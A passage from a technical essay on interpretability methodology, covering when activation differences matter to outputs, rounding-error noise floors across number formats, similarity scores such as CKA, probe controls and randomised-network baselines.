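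This no longer holds when the network is nonlinear. In the toy network, take X to be the two final states, (0.1, 8) and (−0.1, −8). Any change to b is in the null space, and so is any change of less than 0.1 to a. Adding (0.06, 0) has no effect, but doubling it to (0.12, 0) turns −0.1 into 0.02 and flips the second output. A small change can therefore have no effect even along the only direction the output depends on. To find out whether a difference between two runs matters, an experimenter has to test it at its actual size.

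The null space also depends on what counts as the output. If the toy network's output were the number a instead of its sign, every change to a would have an effect. In a language model, a change can leave the top token in place but alter its probability. Grant and colleagues note that a change with no effect on the final output may still alter the layers in between, so it can invalidate a claim about how a particular layer works even when it doesn't affect a claim about the answer.

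Whether a change is inert also depends on the inputs. Adding a third state, (0.01, 3), to X excludes every change that lowers a by 0.01 or more. Grant and colleagues call a change dormant if it has no effect in some contexts but does in others. In a small network they built, an edit yields the intended answer when a context input is below 0.75 and a different answer when it is above. Ruling out dormant changes would require testing every possible context, which isn't feasible in practice, so a change described as inert has only been shown to be inert on the inputs tested.

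### One direction, two outputs

In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) show how much the distinction between noise and signal depends on the choice of output. They trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next state from its current state. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the hidden layer almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 1.00.

To test for use, they took the probe's direction, a unit vector u, and replaced the component of one activation along it with the component from another:

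h_new = h(s) + u (u · h(s′) − u · h(s))

Here s is the original state and s′ is the donor state. The rest of the network was then run, and τ is the correlation between the resulting change in the output and the difference in energy between donor and original. It is near 1 if the output follows the inserted energy and near 0 if the two are unrelated.

For the network's own prediction of the next state, τ was −0.01, and the swap had less effect than one along a random direction. Liao and Cao then trained a new readout on the same frozen activations to predict the pendulum's turning point, which depends only on its energy. For this readout, τ was 0.97, and the swap had 25 times the effect of one along a random direction. The network doesn't need the energy to predict the next state, because the pendulum's position and speed are enough.

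The title attributes the result to the training objective, but the original network never changed in this test. It is unsurprising that a readout trained on an energy-related target relies on energy. But the activations, the direction and the swap were the same in both cases, so examining the activations alone could not have shown whether the direction was used.

The result also held in Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter model of fluid flow trained by other researchers. Kinetic energy was readable with an R² of 0.92, but τ was 0.06 for the model's own prediction and 0.85 for a readout trained to use kinetic energy.

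A swap along one direction can miss information that the network also stores along others, and Liao and Cao found such redundancy. They report that energy stayed inert even when they swapped subspaces of 5 and 16 dimensions, which makes it less likely that the network uses energy through other directions. A swap can also make a quantity seem used when it is not. Changing linear momentum, for example, necessarily changes the output, because momentum is a weighted sum of velocities, which are part of the predicted state. Liao and Cao treat such cases separately. Their figures here need caution because they report a τ of −1.02 in one case, and no correlation can be below −1.

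The distinction mattered in practice in another of their experiments, with twelve models trained on a task that allowed a shortcut. The relevant quantity could be read out perfectly from all twelve. On data where the shortcut failed, the models that relied on it fell to 0.14 accuracy, while those that used the quantity stayed at 1.00. The difference in τ between the two kinds of readout correlated with this accuracy at 0.97. Since the models fall into two groups, the correlation mostly shows that the measure can tell the groups apart.

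### Information about the stimulus that informs the choice

Neuroscientists face the same problem with less control, because they can rarely rerun a brain with one component swapped. In *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) propose looking for "intersection information", the overlap between the information in neural activity about a stimulus and the information in it about the animal's choice.

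Neural activity can carry information about both a stimulus and a choice without any overlap between the two. In one example, two neurons both fire early for a green stimulus and late for a blue one, so the sum of their firing times identifies the colour. The rest of the brain has no record of when the stimulus appeared, so it can use only the difference between the two times. That difference carries information about the choice, but the colour information in the sum does not affect the choice.

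Their simplest measure is the share of trials in which a decoder correctly identifies the stimulus from the activity and the animal also chooses correctly. If the decoder is right 80 per cent of the time and the animal 75 per cent, and their successes are unrelated, both will be right in 60 per cent of trials. A higher share suggests that the animal does better when the neurons carry accurate information.

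Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant for behavior*, replaced this with a measure in bits that needs no decoder. For stimulus S, neural response R and choice C, it is

II(S; R; C) = min{ SI(C : {S; R}), SI(S : {R; C}) }

SI(C : {S; R}) is the shared information about C, which S and R each provide on their own. Pica and colleagues compute it as the largest value of I(S; R) − I(S; R | C) over all joint distributions that keep the observed relations between S and C and between R and C. Shared information alone is not enough, because two independent variables can share information about a third. Taking the minimum guarantees that the result is zero when the response is independent of the stimulus. The result also never exceeds the information between any two of the three variables.

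In 299 neurons from rats that distinguished textures with their whiskers, spike timing and spike rate carried similar amounts of information about the texture, about 0.009 bits each. The intersection information was 0.007 bits for timing and 0.003 bits for rate, which suggests that the rats relied more on timing. The analysis depended on the rats' mistakes, because the stimulus and the choice differ only on trials where the rat is wrong.

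The measure fails on the toy network, which makes no mistakes. The input, b and the output match perfectly, so b has the maximum intersection information of 1 bit, the same as a, although the network doesn't use b to compute the output. Panzeri and colleagues describe the equivalent case in a brain, where one area may only receive a copy of information that another area uses to drive the choice. Pica and colleagues acknowledge that their statistic cannot distinguish causal involvement from such a correlation, and both papers recommend combining it with direct manipulation of neural activity.

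A feature can also contribute to performance when its intersection information is zero, although Pica and colleagues write that it cannot. Suppose r_1 is a random bit, r_2 is 1 exactly when r_1 differs from the stimulus, and the choice is 1 exactly when r_1 and r_2 differ. The choice is then always correct. Taken alone, r_1 is independent of the stimulus and has no intersection information, yet flipping it flips the choice. Only the pair together has the full bit of intersection information. A value of zero therefore rules out a contribution only for a set of features that includes any partners they work with.

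### Why unused information stays, and when it goes

In *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues examined when a trained network drops information it doesn't use. They trained recurrent networks, which update their state over time, on a task with a colour followed by a shape that was either thick or thin. Whether a trial earned a reward depended on the combination of colour and shape, not on the width.

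In one study, networks of 50 neurons were trained with different amounts of random noise added to each neuron and different penalties on firing rates, which stand for the energy cost of neural activity. When both the noise and the penalty were low, a linear decoder could easily read the width, but this became hard when either was higher. With moderate levels of both, the networks also suppressed the colour before the shape appeared, when they did not yet need the colour. All these networks performed the task about equally well, so whether a network has kept irrelevant information cannot be judged from good performance.

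Training does little to remove unused information unless it interferes with the task or uses energy, so what a network holds may be left over from its initialisation. When Stroud and colleagues started training with large random input weights, every feature was readable at the start and remained so. A language model's forward pass has little noise apart from rounding error, and weight decay penalises large weights rather than large activations. By analogy, language models should retain a good deal of unused information, although this study did not test them.

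In the same study, however, recordings of 376 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys showed that the width and the early colour became harder to decode as the animals learned the task. Networks can also fail to make an unneeded quantity accessible at all. When Liao and Cao trained a network to predict the next state of a wave, the wave's energy was barely readable, with an R² of 0.13, compared with 0.99 in a network trained on an energy-related target.

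Kleinman and colleagues found a similar loss between brain areas. Their monkeys judged whether a checkerboard was mostly red or mostly green and reached for the target of that colour, which could be on the left or the right. The final movement requires only the direction. A decoder recovered the direction on 86 per cent of trials from the prefrontal cortex and on 88 per cent from the premotor cortex, which is closer to the movement. Between the same two areas, accuracy fell from 57 to 51 per cent for the colour and from 59 to 52 per cent for the arrangement of the targets, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

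Both drops are statistically significant but small, and they are averages over recording sessions that varied widely. Even in the prefrontal cortex, the decoder recovered the colour reliably in only 54 per cent of sessions. In its assessment, the journal eLife calls the evidence for the main interpretation, that the brain compresses information between areas, "not complete". The comparison with a transformer is also loose, because the premotor cortex receives only what other areas send it, whereas a residual stream passes everything on unless a later layer cancels it.

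## Rounding error as a growing difference known to be noise

If a model processes the same prompt twice, storing its numbers in a different format each time, the activations of the two runs differ. This difference comes entirely from rounding, so it is all noise as far as the prompt's content is concerned, yet it still grows with depth. In most other comparisons, nobody knows in advance which part of the difference is noise.

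### Where rounding error comes from

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent that sets its scale. Of the two common 16-bit formats, BF16 keeps 7 bits after the leading digit and FP16 keeps 10. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23. Neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, and 0.0625 apart between 8 and 16. FP16 numbers are eight times closer together but cover a narrower range.

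Because the computer rounds after each step, the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to about 1.0078. If the computer adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the sum rounds back to 1, and it rounds to 1 again after adding 0.0027. In FP32 both orders give the same result.

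Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts and add them in parallel. The split depends on the type and number of GPUs and on the batch size (the number of prompts processed together). Yuan and colleagues varied these settings for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that always picked its top-scoring token. Over 90 per cent of its answers to a set of maths problems differed somewhere between settings in BF16, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32.

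*Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the rounding error to the step where the GPU stores a result. The GPU programs examined in the paper mostly add in FP32 and then round the total to 16 bits, though attention also rounds some intermediate results. A model stores several results in every layer, so every layer adds new error.

### The same noise, different outcomes

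Du and colleagues measured this error in TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 layers. They ran the model on 100 maths word problems in both BF16 and FP16, always selecting the top-scoring token. Repeated runs in the same format were identical to the last bit.

At the first generated token, the average length of the difference between formats grew more than 400-fold, from 0.002 at the first layer to 0.92 at the last. But the activations also got longer. The difference was 0.39 per cent of their length at the first layer and stayed below 1.3 per cent at every later layer. The first generated token was the same in both formats for all 100 problems.

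The choice of measure again affects the reported result. Zhu and colleagues use squared error and describe exponential growth with depth, while *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) uses relative length and reports no amplification with depth.

Later in the text, the two formats picked different tokens on 59 of the 100 problems. Du and colleagues compared the activations at the point of divergence with those at a matched step in the 41 problems where the whole outputs agreed:

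| | Outputs diverged | Outputs agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the difference at the last layer | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| Length of the difference between the logits | 4.93 | 5.56 |
| Mean logit margin | 0.039 | 5.73 |

The difference was slightly shorter where the outputs diverged. The margin was about 150 times smaller.

The figure of 0.039 must be a mean, though the paper calls these margins medians in one place. The margin was exactly zero in 30 of the 59 diverging cases, so the median is zero. A separate analysis in the paper gives means of 0.015 and 3.93, and medians of 0 and 2.69. The gap between the groups is large whichever figures are used.

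Exact ties between logits are common because BF16 is coarse. Logits of 12.30 and 12.29 both round to 12.3125, and the software chooses between them by a fixed rule. They remain distinct in FP16.

Comparing only the length of the noise could miss a difference in direction, which matters because only the component along the line between the top two tokens can change their order. Du and colleagues found that this component averaged 0.025 where the outputs diverged and 0.026 where they agreed, and a statistical test for equivalence supported treating the two as the same.

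The network had settled on a token more firmly in the agreeing cases. When Du and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to the activation at layer 20, one layer before the last, the token the network eventually selected already ranked first in 90 per cent of the agreeing cases and 39 per cent of the diverging ones.

### The flip condition

The exact condition for a flip follows from comparing two scores. Let z(a) be the leader's logit in one run and z(b) a rival's, and let Δ(a) and Δ(b) be the amounts by which they change in the other run. The rival wins there if

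z(b) + Δ(b) > z(a) + Δ(a)

Moving the original scores to one side gives

Δ(b) − Δ(a) > z(a) − z(b)

Leaving ties aside, the leader loses its place exactly when some rival gains more on it than the original margin between them.

Suppose the leader scores 12.3125 and the rival 12.25, a margin of 0.0625. In the other format, the leader's score drops by 0.0625 and the rival's rises by 0.0625. The rival gains 0.125 on the leader, which is more than the margin, so the choice changes. If the rival had started at 6.5625, the margin would have been 5.75, and the same gain would not have changed the choice.

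In TinyLlama, a single logit typically changed by 0.026. If the changes in two logits are unrelated, the gap between them typically changes by √2 times as much, or about 0.037. This is close to the mean margin in the cases that diverged and much smaller than the mean margin in the others.

### Repairing the close calls

If flips happen at close calls, more precise scores at those steps should prevent some of them. Du and colleagues recomputed the final projection, the multiplication by the unembedding matrix, in FP32 whenever the margin fell below 0.001. This happened at roughly 1 per cent of steps. They then counted how many of the 100 problems produced exactly the same text in both formats:

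| Change to both runs | Exact agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 41 |
| Round the logits to multiples of 0.001 before comparing them | 41 |
| Recompute the top few logits in FP32 at low-margin steps | 63 |
| Recompute the whole final projection in FP32 at low-margin steps | 63 |
| Recompute the final projection in FP32 at every step | 60 |
| Recompute the final normalisation as well as the projection | 44 |
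| Compute the whole model in FP32, with weights stored in 16 bits | 88 |

Rounding to multiples of 0.001 had no effect because the scores computed in the two formats usually differed by much more than 0.001. Recomputing only the top two logits worked as well as recomputing all 32,000, which suggests that when the top token changed, the new one had nearly always been ranked second.

Extending the repair to the final normalisation undid most of the gain. Du and colleagues explain that a partly recomputed run matches neither of the original runs, so it can flip at steps where those two agreed. Computing the whole model in FP32 raised agreement to 88 per cent, so more precision is not harmful in itself. They attribute the remaining disagreement to the weights, which had been rounded differently for storage.

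The repair ran in 30 of the 59 diverging cases and fixed 22 of them. In the other 29, the margin was above the repair's threshold of 0.001, and Du and colleagues attribute the divergence to error accumulated in earlier layers. They call these margins decisive, which seems too strong. Even if the 30 smaller margins were all zero, the overall mean of 0.039 implies that the other 29 averaged about 0.08, only about twice the typical change in the gap, so these were close calls too.

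Du and colleagues also used activation patching to locate the source of the flips. In 34 cases where the flip recurred when they reran that step alone, they replaced the BF16 activation at one layer with the FP16 one. Patches before the last layer produced the FP16 run's token in about 36 per cent of cases on average, compared with 65 per cent for a patch at the last layer and 71 per cent for one after the final normalisation. They conclude that the end of the network is mainly responsible. But the test gives late patches some advantage, because an early patch removes only the error made up to that point, and the remaining layers still round in BF16.

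### When the accumulated error dominates

The repair corrects only rounding error that arises in the final projection. Du and colleagues tested an FP8 format, which uses 8 bits per number and keeps 3 of them after the leading digit. They first used it for the final projection alone, and only 30 per cent of TinyLlama's outputs matched those from BF16. Recomputing the projection in FP32 whenever the margin was below 0.25 raised agreement to 100 per cent, because the activations entering the projection were identical in the two runs.

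They then used FP8 in every linear layer, which is closer to how companies would deploy it. Agreement fell to 10 per cent, and the same repair raised it by about one point. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.25 made no difference. They estimated the relative difference between the final activations at about 0.45, roughly a hundred times their estimate for BF16 against FP16. A precise final projection can't remove a difference already present in the activations. It only computes the scores for each activation more accurately.

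So the size of the error does matter when it changes enough. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern across formats. They asked five models 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions and counted how often the final answer differed from that of an FP32 reference run. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were:

| Format | Mean squared error in the final activation | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.0013 | 8.03 |
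| FP16 | 0.000026 | 3.84 |
| FP32 | 0.00000000016 | 0.01 |

The number of changed answers is far from proportional to the squared error, since cutting the error 50-fold only halved that number. A model with a larger error also doesn't always have a larger share of changed answers. In BF16, Qwen3-32B had more than twice the squared error of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.0046 against 0.0019), but 9 per cent of its answers changed, compared with 17 per cent for the Llama model.

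The flip condition explains both results. When researchers change the format but keep the model and the questions, the noise changes while the margins stay roughly the same, so more noise means more flips. When they compare prompts using the same pair of formats, the noise stays about the same but the margins vary widely, so the size of a difference barely predicts whether it will change the output.

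### Deciding an answer without informing it

Rounding error can also change whether an answer is right. Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 100 maths problems in both BF16 and FP16. The model answered 27 correctly in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but it got 19 problems right in only one format, 9 in BF16 and 10 in FP16. Rounding changed the outcome on these 19 problems, but there is no sign that it made correct answers more likely. Digits were eight times as common among the flipped tokens as elsewhere, which helps explain how a small disturbance can alter the result of a calculation.

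Many flips are harmless. On a set of 164 programming problems, the same model wrote different code in the two formats 74 per cent of the time, but the test result was the same in 98 per cent of cases.

This matters for any experiment that changes an activation and checks whether the model's answer changes. A different answer shows that the change had an effect. But when the top two answers are nearly tied, almost any disturbance with a component in the right direction can flip the answer, whether or not it carries the information under study.

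### Measuring a noise floor

Rounding error can also be used to judge differences of unknown origin. An experimenter can run the same prompt several times under settings that should not matter, such as different number formats or batch sizes, and record how much the activations differ at each layer. These differences are the noise floor. If the activations for two different prompts differ by no more than this, rounding alone could have produced the difference.

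Repeating a run under identical settings often gives exactly the same result, so it may not show the effect of rounding error. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports that on Qwen3-4B, a repeated run with a batch size of 8 reproduced every score, whereas changing the batch size from 1 to 8 moved the scores by a median of 0.25 and by as much as 1.75. Five or six of 225 answers changed, some for the better and some for the worse. The study therefore treats a gap of up to three correct answers between two methods as noise.

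The noise floor should be measured in the same number format as the experiment. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, changing the batch size in BF16 moved a Gemma model's activations by 0.49 per cent of their length, slightly more than switching from FP32 to BF16 did. FP16 produced about an eighth as much noise, so a floor measured in FP16 would be far too low for an experiment in BF16. The same study compared batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and found that the activations differed by about the same amount for each pair. Each batch size therefore acts like a new random sample of the noise, and several of them give a usable estimate of it, because a steady drift with batch size would have put 4 and 16 furthest apart.

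Without this check, rounding error can be mistaken for a real effect. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) describes a measure of how much each layer contributes to a difference. The measure was similar across tasks in BF16, but recomputing it in FP32 shrank it to between 14 and 23 per cent of its BF16 value. Most of the original value was rounding error, which looked universal because it doesn't depend on the task. Comparisons between conditions still held because rounding had contributed about equally to both.

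Engineers also use expected rounding error as a baseline for finding bugs. *TTrace* (2025), which checks software that trains a model across many processors, estimates this error by slightly disturbing the inputs. Errors well above the estimate point to a fault in the code.

*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ranges of disturbance to the input. The smallest disturbances leave the output unchanged, somewhat larger ones give results dominated by rounding, and for the largest, the real change to the input outweighs the rounding. The threshold below which disturbances have no effect on the output varies from input to input.

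The floor also depends on direction. Suppose rounding produces a difference of length 0.5 in an activation with 2,048 entries. If the difference is spread evenly over all directions, its typical component along any one is 0.5/√2048, or about 0.011. A real difference of 0.1 along a known direction is then well below the floor for length but about nine times the floor for that direction. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* reports that in practice the noise tends to be largest along the directions in which the activations vary most, so the experimenter has to measure the floor along the direction of interest.

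A difference that exceeds the rounding floor has some cause other than rounding, but the network may not use it. In the toy network, the difference in b would exceed any rounding floor, yet it had no effect on the output.

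## What can be learned by reading activations alone

A difference between two conditions can exceed the rounding floor and still be small next to the ordinary variation between prompts. To judge whether anyone could tell the conditions apart, researchers compare the distance between their average activations with the spread around those averages. They project every activation onto a line, which turns it into a single number, and compute the discriminability index d':

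d' = |mean(A) − mean(B)| / √(½ (var(A) + var(B)))

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses this formula. When both conditions have the same standard deviation, d' is the difference between the means divided by that standard deviation.

Suppose the mean activations for two classes of input are 0.5 apart at an early layer, where the standard deviation is 1, and 5 apart at a late layer, where it is 10. Then d', the distance between the means divided by the standard deviation, is 0.5 at both layers. If the values in each class follow a bell curve, the best threshold sorts 60 per cent of activations correctly at either layer, so the tenfold growth in distance does not make the classes easier to tell apart.

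*CLUE* (2025) plots the distance between the average activations for successful and failed reasoning attempts. This distance grows with depth, which the paper interprets as "stronger correctness signals at deeper layers". The growth alone can't show this, because the spread within each group may have grown just as fast. The paper's plots of the two groups are better evidence, because the groups overlap in early layers and form clusters in late ones. Distance and separation relative to spread do follow different trends in some models. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) compares prompts about short and long time horizons. Their separation relative to spread peaks between 19 and 33 per cent of the way through every model tested and then falls, while the activations become about a hundred times longer.

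*The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) warns against raw distance for this reason, and divides it by the total spread over all dimensions. Dividing this way corrects for growth but can hide a real separation. Suppose two means are 2 apart along one of 4,096 dimensions, and the standard deviation is 1 in every dimension. Then d' along that one dimension is 2, enough to sort 84 per cent of activations correctly, but the total spread is √4096 = 64, so the ratio is only 0.03.

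Another direction can separate two conditions better than the line through their means. Suppose an activation has two entries, s + n and n, where s is 0.5 or −0.5 depending on the condition and n varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10. The means differ only in the first entry, where d' is 0.1. But subtracting the second entry from the first leaves s, which identifies the condition every time.

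A low d' doesn't rule out an effect on the answer. Suppose an instruction lowers the score of "True" relative to "False" by 0.5 on every prompt, and this gap varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10. Then d' is 0.05, and you can barely tell from a single activation's position along this line whether the instruction was given. Yet the answer flips on every prompt where "True" would otherwise have led by less than 0.5.

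### What similarity scores measure

Similarity scores compare whole sets of activations without singling out a variable. A common one is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing layers and networks. The researcher runs the same n inputs through both, stacks the activations as the rows of two matrices X and Y, and subtracts the average from each column. Then

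CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. An equivalent method is to make a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs in X, make another for Y, and take the cosine similarity of the two tables. CKA is therefore high when inputs with similar activations in one set also have similar activations in the other.

Rotating or reflecting all the activations in one set, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves CKA unchanged. This is sensible when comparing two separately trained networks, whose directions have no shared meaning. It is a drawback when comparing two conditions in the same network, because the later layers have fixed weights and respond to particular directions. An instruction could therefore change every answer while CKA stays at exactly 1. If it adds the same vector to every activation, subtracting the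 averages removes that vector. If it reverses one direction, as nearly happened to the true–false direction in the lying runs, the change is a reflection, which CKA ignores.

CKA also gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. If one direction has a variance of 10 and another a variance of 1, deleting the second lowers CKA only from 1 to 10/√101, or 0.995. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found this weakness when they deleted principal components from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with those of least variance. They had to delete 97 per cent of the components before CKA differed more between the original and reduced layers than between two copies of BERT trained from different random starts. By then, a probe's accuracy at classifying sentiment had dropped from 80 to 63 per cent, where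 chance is 50.

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a demonstration of the opposite failure, in which moving one data point in one of two identical sets can bring CKA close to zero, even though the classes remain as easy to separate as before.

Similarity measures such as CKA give even unrelated activations a positive score. For two sets of independent random numbers with d dimensions and n inputs, CKA is about d/(n + d), which is 0.8 for 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for this by repeatedly shuffling how the two sets of activations are paired and recomputing the score. Earlier studies had reported that vision and language models become more alike as they grow. After the correction, most of that trend disappeared from measures such as CKA, though the models still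 agreed on which inputs are close neighbours.

None of these scores measures how much a difference between activations matters to the output. *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) compared distances between activations with differences between the predictions that followed, using a thousand text passages and three models. When the activations belonged to different words, ordinary distance had no stable relationship with the difference in predictions at any depth. The angle between activations had one, but only in roughly the last third of the layers. *Fisher-IRG* (2026) grouped displacements whose lengths differed by at most 10 per cent and counted the groups in which the effects on the output differed at least twofold. It found 50 such groups out of 109 at the first layer of a Mistral model, and between 5 and 30 per cent at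 the next six layers.

### Training a probe and checking it

A probe tests for one chosen variable. To train a linear probe for whether the prompt asks for a lie, a researcher records the activation at one layer and position for many prompts, labels each with its instruction, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

is near 1 for lying prompts and near 0 for honest ones. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on activations that played no part in the fitting.

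That last step is essential because a probe with 4,096 weights can typically fit any labels, even random ones, for up to 4,097 prompts. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained four probes of increasing size to read a model's eventual answer from its state before it began to reason. Accuracy rose with probe size from 30 to 96 per cent on the training data but stayed between 16 and 19 per cent on held-out data, about what guessing would give.

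Held-out prompts also need different wording from the training prompts. If every lying prompt contains "You must lie", a probe can score perfectly on new prompts by detecting that phrase. Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore wrote separate templates for training, for choosing the probe's settings and for the final test.

A probe uses anything that separates its two sets of inputs. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses probes meant to detect whether a model saw a text during training. Researchers had often taken the seen and unseen texts from different dates, so the texts differed in topic and style, and a classifier with no access to the model could tell many of them apart. When both sets came from the same dataset, one such probe scored 54.0 and 51.9 on a scale where chance is 50. Braun's protocol compares the probe with a baseline based on surface features of the text. This baseline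 varied by up to 29.1 percentage points between layers, so a peak in a probe's accuracy may reflect only how the layers carry surface features.

The correction for surface features is itself an estimate. Braun's only nominally significant result had a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect) of 0.0075. When Braun included the uncertainty of the correction, the p-value rose to 0.0745, and the result was inconclusive under the protocol.

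Shuffling the labels and retraining the probe shows what accuracy to expect when the activations carry no information about the labels. It can also expose a wrong assumption about chance accuracy. In a test with four answer options, Han and colleagues expected 33 per cent accuracy with shuffled labels but got 42.6 per cent, because models tend to discuss options in order, which made some labels more common than others.

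A control task tests how much a probe can learn by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on the language model ELMo to label each word with its part of speech. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising the assignments. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

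| Probe and layer | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The second layer had slightly lower accuracy than the first but higher selectivity, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

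*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) both present selectivity as a standard check. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the underlying assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. The activations contain the identity of each word, which determines its random label, so a probe that is good at extracting what the activations contain may do well on both tasks and have low selectivity.

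Choosing the best layer also inflates a probe's accuracy. With 100 test prompts and two equally common labels, a useless probe scores 50 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 32 such independent probes would average about 60 per cent. Probes at neighbouring layers give similar results, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

One way to avoid inflating accuracy by picking the best layer is to choose the layer on one set of prompts and report accuracy on another. Ravulapalli and Chadha left out a plot from their earlier work because they had chosen its layer by test accuracy. For similarity scores, Gröger and colleagues repeat the whole search on shuffled data, and the best score from the real data has to beat the best scores from the shuffled data. Correcting for the search matters even more when comparing every layer of one model with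 every layer of another, since two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs.

### Dead salmons and untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a deeper version of this problem, since many of the methods used there produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

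The paper's simplest demonstration uses a BERT model with random weights and 300 film reviews. Several principal components of the model's activations correlated with the reviews' sentiment at p < 0.05. About 12 of 240 unrelated tests should pass that threshold by chance, and correcting for the number of tests removes these correlations. But a probe also predicted sentiment better than chance, and such a correction does not account for that result.

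A probe can work on a random network because the network still gives every word its own vector. The probe can learn which vectors stand for words like "terrible" even if the network has computed nothing about sentiment.

The paper therefore compares each trained network with 100 randomised copies. If T is the probe's accuracy and B the number of copies, then

p = (1 + number of copies with accuracy at least T) / (B + 1)

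Twenty copies are enough to reach p < 0.05, since 1/21 is 0.048.

On 1,000 reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing. Their accuracy was not significantly above that of probes on the randomised copies at any layer, though the gap widened in later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised copies. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The randomised copies kept the trained word vectors, which explained about 45 per cent of the variance in the coordinates. After the random layers, this fell to 38 per cent. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the gap was well beyond chance.

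The comparison measures what the trained layers add, so a layer that fails it may still contain the information. The paper warns against concluding from the part-of-speech result that the information is missing, because the word vectors already contain much of it. A network could still rely on information that was available from the start.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. The choice of alternative should depend on the claim. Randomised layers can test whether the information was already in the input, and partly trained checkpoints can test whether it appears early in training. Randomly rotating the activations tests claims about individual neurons, but it doesn't test an ordinary linear probe, because the probe's weights can rotate to match.

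Such tests do not solve what the paper considers the deeper problem, that incompatible explanations can fit the same data equally well, as a and b did in the toy network. One objection to the paper's programme is that better methods will remove these failures. The paper replies that many of the improved methods, such as probes with limited capacity and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time.

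### Projecting a difference onto the output

Projection connects an activation to the output through the network's own weights instead of a trained classifier. The earlier formula for the effect on a score gap left out the final normalisation. To include it for a model that uses RMSNorm, let v be u_1 − u_2 multiplied by the learned scale. The gap between the two scores is then

h_L · v / rms(h_L)

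If one layer adds a vector c to the residual stream and later layers leave it in place, c contributes c · v / rms(h_L), which is its direct effect.

Dividing by rms(h_L) complicates comparisons between runs. If h_L · v is 4 and rms(h_L) is 2, the gap is 2. If a second run's h_L differs only in directions perpendicular to v, h_L · v is still 4, but if the difference raises rms(h_L) to 4, the gap falls to 1. Such a difference can't change which of the two tokens leads, but it does change their probabilities.

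Before the last layer, projecting a difference between activations onto the output misses everything that later layers do with that difference. Suppose, ignoring normalisation, that the state is (x, y), the score gap is y, and a later layer adds max(0, x) to y. If the state is (3, 0) in run A and (−1, 0) in run B, the difference is (4, 0) and its projection onto the output is zero. After the later layer the states are (3, 3) and (−1, 0), so the score gaps differ by 3. Conversely, a difference with a large projection at one layer may have no direct effect if the next layer cancels it.

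A gradient takes the later layers into account. It gives the change in the final score gap per unit change in each entry of an earlier activation, and its dot product with the difference is an estimate of the total effect. But the gradient describes only small changes around one activation. In run B, where x is −1, the gradient with respect to x is 0, so the estimate is 0. In run A, the gradient is 1 and the estimate is 4. The true effect is 3. Activation plateaus cause the same problem in real networks, because a gradient taken on a plateau will be small even if the full difference crosses into another region.

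Gradients also depend on the score for which they are computed. Ravulapalli and Chadha computed them at a middle layer for the margin of the correct answer. In all five sizes of Pythia they could test, a probe given the full activation improved over training relative to one limited to the main gradient directions. They do not conclude that the model ignores the other directions. Their gradients use the correct label, which the model doesn't have, and pass through all the later layers, so the gradients do not isolate how the model uses the activation.

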